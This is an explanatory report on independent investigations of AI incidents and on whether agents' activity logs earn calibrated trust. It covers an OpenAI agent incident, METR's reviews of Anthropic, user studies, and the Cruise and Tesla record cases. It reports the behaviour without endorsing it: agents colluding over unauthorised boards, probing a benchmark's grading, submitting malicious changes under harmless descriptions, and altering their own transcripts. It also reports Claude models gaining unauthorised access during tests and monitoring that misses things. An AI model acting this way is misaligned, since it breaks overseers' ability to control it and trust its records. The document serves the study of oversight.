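To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, often because the agent's computing environment had restarted. Allowing for this, they estimate that they had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

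The board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, so checking one against the other is like comparing the shop's log with the bank's ledger. A sample of 100 messages is large enough for a rough answer. If 92 of them had turned up, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would be about 85% to 96%.

But it can't reveal activity that never reached the board, and agents also exchanged information elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same internal software. The investigators thought this plausible but didn't examine it carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggested the remaining channels carried only a small minority of the communication.

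Another weakness of the records was that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though all the alterations the investigators found were small.

### Reliance on AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they used AI agents to search for patterns and pick out passages for them to read. This cost an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

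The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The analysts made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious changes to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst thought the first might have been too harsh.

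Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, but they acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the analysts. They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of it. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The counts are probably more reliable than the anecdotes. Whether an agent posted on the board is a simple question, and the investigators could check the answer against the board. An anecdote about an agent's motives depends on which passages the analyst model picked and how it summarised the rest. A second model from another company would have been a useful check on both the counts and the anecdotes, since it would be less likely to share the first model's biases.

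### Terms of access

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Most were close to questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

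The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR had called for shortly before. The table compares that access with what OpenAI granted.

| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
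| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Relevant events happened before and after the dates it covered. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July.

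OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could state whether important information was missing. They report that, apart from the redactions they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others.

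### The dispute over independence

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, answered their questions and provided more data when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment apart from the credits. They also acknowledge a conflict. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

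Cotra (2026) makes a broader case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing evidence and not just verdicts. Other companies can learn from the details, outside scientists can form their own views, and readers can judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Without the evidence, a company could hire friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Cotra argues that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as its writers can. That goes slightly too far, because the investigators published their methods but not their code or their instructions to the AI analysts, and readers can't see the transcripts.

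Critics replied in online discussions that OpenAI had too much control for the report to count as independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the text and can refuse access next time. Some objected to the size of the team and to the use of a model that had joined the attack. Others said the investigators should have refused to take part once they learned that the agents' cooperation had begun before the main period they studied. In the critics' view, OpenAI got credit for openness without real scrutiny, and the law should require access after serious incidents, as it does for transport accidents.

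The critics are right about the terms, and the investigators disclosed nearly all of the facts on which the criticism rests. But the investigators did more than endorse OpenAI's account. They found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark graded them, whereas early coverage, including The Decoder's, had described an attempt to steal its answers. They also published findings embarrassing for OpenAI, such as the number of supposedly isolated agents that had cooperated. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did that week. The investigators never examined OpenAI's safeguards or its repairs, so the report is no evidence that the safeguards were adequate or that the repairs will work.

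### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Preparing evidence for outsiders can expose gaps in a company's own search. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR.

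Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a scanner that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also judging transcripts of other Claude models, which raises the same worry as GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy for the agents it studied.

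In October, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody had intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

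The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But readers of the public version had no way to notice that the omission made the monitoring look better.

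Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report, so they couldn't check the examples against the underlying logs. Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get much closer access, similar to an employee's. The company says that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially.

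Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that this kind of arrangement is too weak. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The comparison with accountants is fair, though few people outside the AI companies have the skills for this work, and many of them know someone who works at one.

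The first results of the closer access appeared in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low in July, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The public can check less of the November evaluation than of the October review, although the November evaluators saw far more evidence. The October reviewers saw little, but they could publish all of their reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the November evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators published a table of the important evidence they could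 and could not discuss, but they still had to ask readers to trust their judgment.

The shop's auditor may face the same choice on a smaller scale, because the model's supplier might share its test results only in confidence. Before starting work, the auditor should get a written right to state what the supplier withheld and whether it affected the conclusions. METR had that right in November, so outsiders know how much of the evidence is missing.

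## Testing whether records earn trust

A company that shows its records to customers usually hopes they will trust it more. Experiments can test whether customers do, but more trust isn't always good.

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and *trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves it. Trust is *calibrated* when people rely on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people who used AI agents as everyday assistants, also distinguishes trust from reliance, which is seen in behaviour such as taking or changing the AI's advice. Trust and reliance are closely related, but a questionnaire measures only what people say.

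### How more trust can do harm

Suppose the shop's agent tells 1,000 customers how much money they will get back. It is right 900 times and offers too little 100 times. Each customer can accept the amount or query it. The shop then adds a badge to the agent's messages that reads "All refunds logged and reviewed". With invented numbers:

| | Right amounts accepted | Wrong amounts accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
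| Before the badge | 720 of 900 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 points |
| After the badge | 855 of 900 (95%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 15 points |

The agent is no better than before. The badge saves 135 customers a needless query, but it leads another 40 to accept too little money. If a query takes $2 worth of a customer's time and a wrong amount costs $50, customers save $270 and lose $2,000. The badge would still look successful in a survey on trust.

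The gap between the two acceptance rates is a simple measure of calibration. Lower trust isn't the aim either, since customers needlessly queried 180 correct amounts before the badge was introduced.

### Experiments with agents' activity logs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also measured confidence when they tested their new review screen, which helped people find errors faster but did not make them much more accurate. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. Four answers came with only the agent's ordinary trace. The other four also came with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant steps in the trace.

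The reported figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either screen. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed more:

| Participant's decision | Ordinary trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure when they were accepting a mistake, but with the new screen they did not. The increase in confidence for wrong answers was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Green ticks may have contributed to the increase, because the screen ticked any requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even if it had not been.

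In an earlier study by the same team, 12 people recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The $340 refund would look reasonable too, since the agent searched, proposed, waited for approval and paid in the proper order.

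These studies compared ways of displaying a trace. None included a group that saw no trace, so they can't show whether seeing a trace is better than not seeing one.

In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 participants supervised a computer-operating agent, once through a chat window and once through a console that showed the state of the task. Average trust was clearly higher with the console (5.54) than with the chat window (4.36), a medium effect (0.55 standard deviations of the individual differences). Trust was higher with the console for 21 people and lower for 7. But the console also gave people more control over the agent, and they reset its work 17 times, compared with 4 in the chat, so they may have trusted it more because they could undo its mistakes.

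*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested understanding instead of trust. Participants looked at ten recorded coding sessions and answered questions such as where an error had occurred. They were faster and more accurate with a visual trace than with the coding agent's own log display. People need this understanding to calibrate their trust, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes the design closest to a test of oversight records. Participants read simulated logs of an agent's week and rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. In one log the agent respects the user's wishes throughout, and in another it keeps acting without the approval the user asked for. The agent always completes its tasks correctly, so task performance can't explain a difference in the ratings. The shop could use the same method to test whether customers mind a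 skipped approval when the amount is right.

None of these experiments varied whether people could see who had approved an action, how long the approval took or what the approver saw. They therefore directly test activity logs, but not an oversight record like the one for step 4.

### Sources, labels and disclosures

Studies of other kinds of transparency are only indirect evidence about logs, but they show that openness can lower trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about research papers and matches each claim to its evidence. Twenty-six people used both this tool and an ordinary interface. They trusted the language model less when they could see the evidence (Cohen's d = 0.44, a small to medium effect), but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly.

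A fall in trust is good if people have noticed real mistakes, but it protects them only if they act on it. Several participants edited little because they had little time, and customers in a hurry might do the same. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which certification labels raised trust in AI and another in which they did not. One proposed explanation is a "tipping point", but accounts of it differ. In one version, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, gives another version, in which labels raise trust below a certain level of trustworthiness and add nothing above it. If the second version is right, labels mainly increase trust in the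 less trustworthy systems.

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined this in *The Transparency Dilemma* across tasks from communication to art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. The effect persisted among people who knew AI well and used it often.

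These experiments measured trust in the people and firms that used AI, and a notice that someone used AI contains far less information than a log. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* that little is known about how the level of detail affects trust. The experiments still give companies a reason not to disclose their use of AI, but the researchers report in their account for the University of Arizona that trust falls even further when others expose it later.

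### What people say and what they do

People say they value assurance. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites Todd and Seay's 2020 analysis of two large surveys, in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. This stated preference about advisers doesn't show that the investors checked anyone's certificate, or that they would read an AI system's log.

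In the study of flowcharts and checklists, participants' behaviour differed from their opinions. On average, they ranked the full trace first for helping them check an answer, but last for overall preference. While judging 105 answers, they turned to it only 14 times. The summaries were meant to make the full trace unnecessary, so this doesn't prove that participants were careless. In the later study of the new screen, several participants said they wouldn't put so much effort into checking in everyday life.

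If a company asks buyers whether they want audit logs, they will probably say yes. To learn whether buyers use the logs, the company has to track how often they open them and whether they then change a decision.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

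*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In a video call the morning after the crash, employees didn't mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical fault kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form required a description of events after the crash. The same day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video, which showed the dragging. Another report ten days after the crash didn't correct the omission.

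Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. The regulator imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise also suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

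The crash itself gave California a reason to act, since the state considered the cars a danger to the public, so it is hard to say how much of the lost trust was due to the incomplete account. But the two fines were for poor reporting, and the recording itself was sound. A busy reader starts with the summary, and attaching a complete file doesn't make a misleading summary honest. The shop would make a similar mistake if it told its auditor only that "an employee approved the refund", even if the attached log showed the four seconds and the missing price.

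### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car's computer packed its data into a "snapshot" and sent it to Tesla. When Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued and asked for the data, Tesla said it had no such file. According to the U.S. District Court, Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla explained that it had searched its index under the identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

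In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the computer's contents. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. In April 2025, Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that the plaintiffs had not persuasively shown it withheld or destroyed data on purpose. She ordered it to repay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

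Both sides then used the snapshot at trial. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, and Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The snapshot could not settle who was to blame. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against the company.

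Nobody can say how much the missing data influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla likewise argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that evidence about the data had prejudiced the jury, but it had an interest in saying so because it wanted a new trial.

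Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now pending before a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asks the court in a brief of 9 July to throw out the award (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. In September 2026 it settled one over a fatal 2023 collision with a fire engine, on confidential terms, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

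An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is hiding a record or just can't find it. Before the shop tells anyone that a transcript doesn't exist, it should search by refund number, customer and date. It should also check whether the software that created the transcript logged sending it, since in Tesla's case that confirmation was on the car's computer.

### Records as a display of control

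Sceptics doubt that detailed records give anyone real control. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability" because people can't check them effectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of agents' own reports, cites interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking agents and relying on rules of thumb, and an observation of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on. A vendor could advertise complete logs even though hardly any customers would probably read them.

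A record can be useful long after the event, as the Tesla snapshot was more than five years after the crash. This is a good reason to keep records, but it does little to support advertising them as a reason to trust today's output.

Another reply is to involve people while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a system in which users inspect, question and redirect an agent at each step. It argues that showing the process at high-stakes points gives people evidence for deciding what to trust and focuses their limited attention where it matters most. That is plausible if the evidence is on the screen, but it wasn't when the shop's $100 rule stopped the agent.

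A company can learn from its access log whether anyone uses its records. If no customer, auditor or engineer has opened a transcript in a year, nobody has used the transcripts to check anything in that time.

### When a name shifts the blame

A record that names a human approver can make that person responsible for an error they had little power to prevent. For years, Tesla had successfully argued that drivers were responsible for crashes involving its technology, and in its motion in the Benavides case it argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Marquette University Law School's pretrial commentary, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, suggested that a jury might be more willing to blame the designers of a system marketed as autonomous.

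The verdict gives some support to both views. It left most of the responsibility with the driver but assigned 33% to Tesla. Without the snapshot, the plaintiffs would have had a harder time showing what the car had detected, so detailed records can move blame towards a designer as well as away from one.

McGee could have watched the road, but employee-118 couldn't see the price without opening the order. The shop's record should therefore also name whoever approved the screen and the $100 rule. Customers only need to know that "a support employee approved this amount", while the auditor should have the employee's name together with the full oversight record. This doesn't guarantee fairness, because a manager can still quote the name and leave out the rest.

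### A test for the shop

The shop can test its records with staged refunds, so that no real customer loses money. It recruits people to play customers and gives each an order confirmation and two refund offers from the agent, one right and one too low. The participants accept or query each offer. Correct decisions earn a bonus, and each query costs a small fee because real queries take time.

The shop assigns participants at random to three groups. One sees only the agent's message. Another also sees the badge, and the third can open the record, which shows the price the agent received, its calculation, and what the employee saw before approving the amount. The badge group is there to separate the effect of the information from the effect of knowing that records exist. The results might look like this:

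| Group | Right offers accepted | Wrong offers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Badge | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Access to the record | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

In this invented example, the badge raises overall acceptance but makes customers worse at telling right offers from wrong ones. The record improves their judgment but lowers acceptance, so the shop would choose the badge if it looked only at acceptance.

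To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap, the shop needs about 125 people per group. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 500 per group. The shop should choose the gap as its main measure before it starts, and wait until participants have made their decisions before asking how much they trust the agent.

Some of the wrong offers should have records that look orderly, for example because the warehouse counted one returned item instead of two. If access to the record makes people accept more of these offers, the shop has reproduced the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. The shop should also track who opens the record, but compare the full groups as assigned, since people who choose to open it may already be more careful.

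In a later trial with real customers, the shop could send a random half of them a link to their refund's record, then use the warehouse's data to find out which refunds were wrong. At the estimated 64 underpayments a quarter, each group would include only about 32, enough to detect a difference in acceptance of roughly 30 percentage points or more. The live trial is therefore better for measuring how often customers open the records and how many needless queries follow. The shop should promptly correct any underpayment it finds, whichever group the customer was in.
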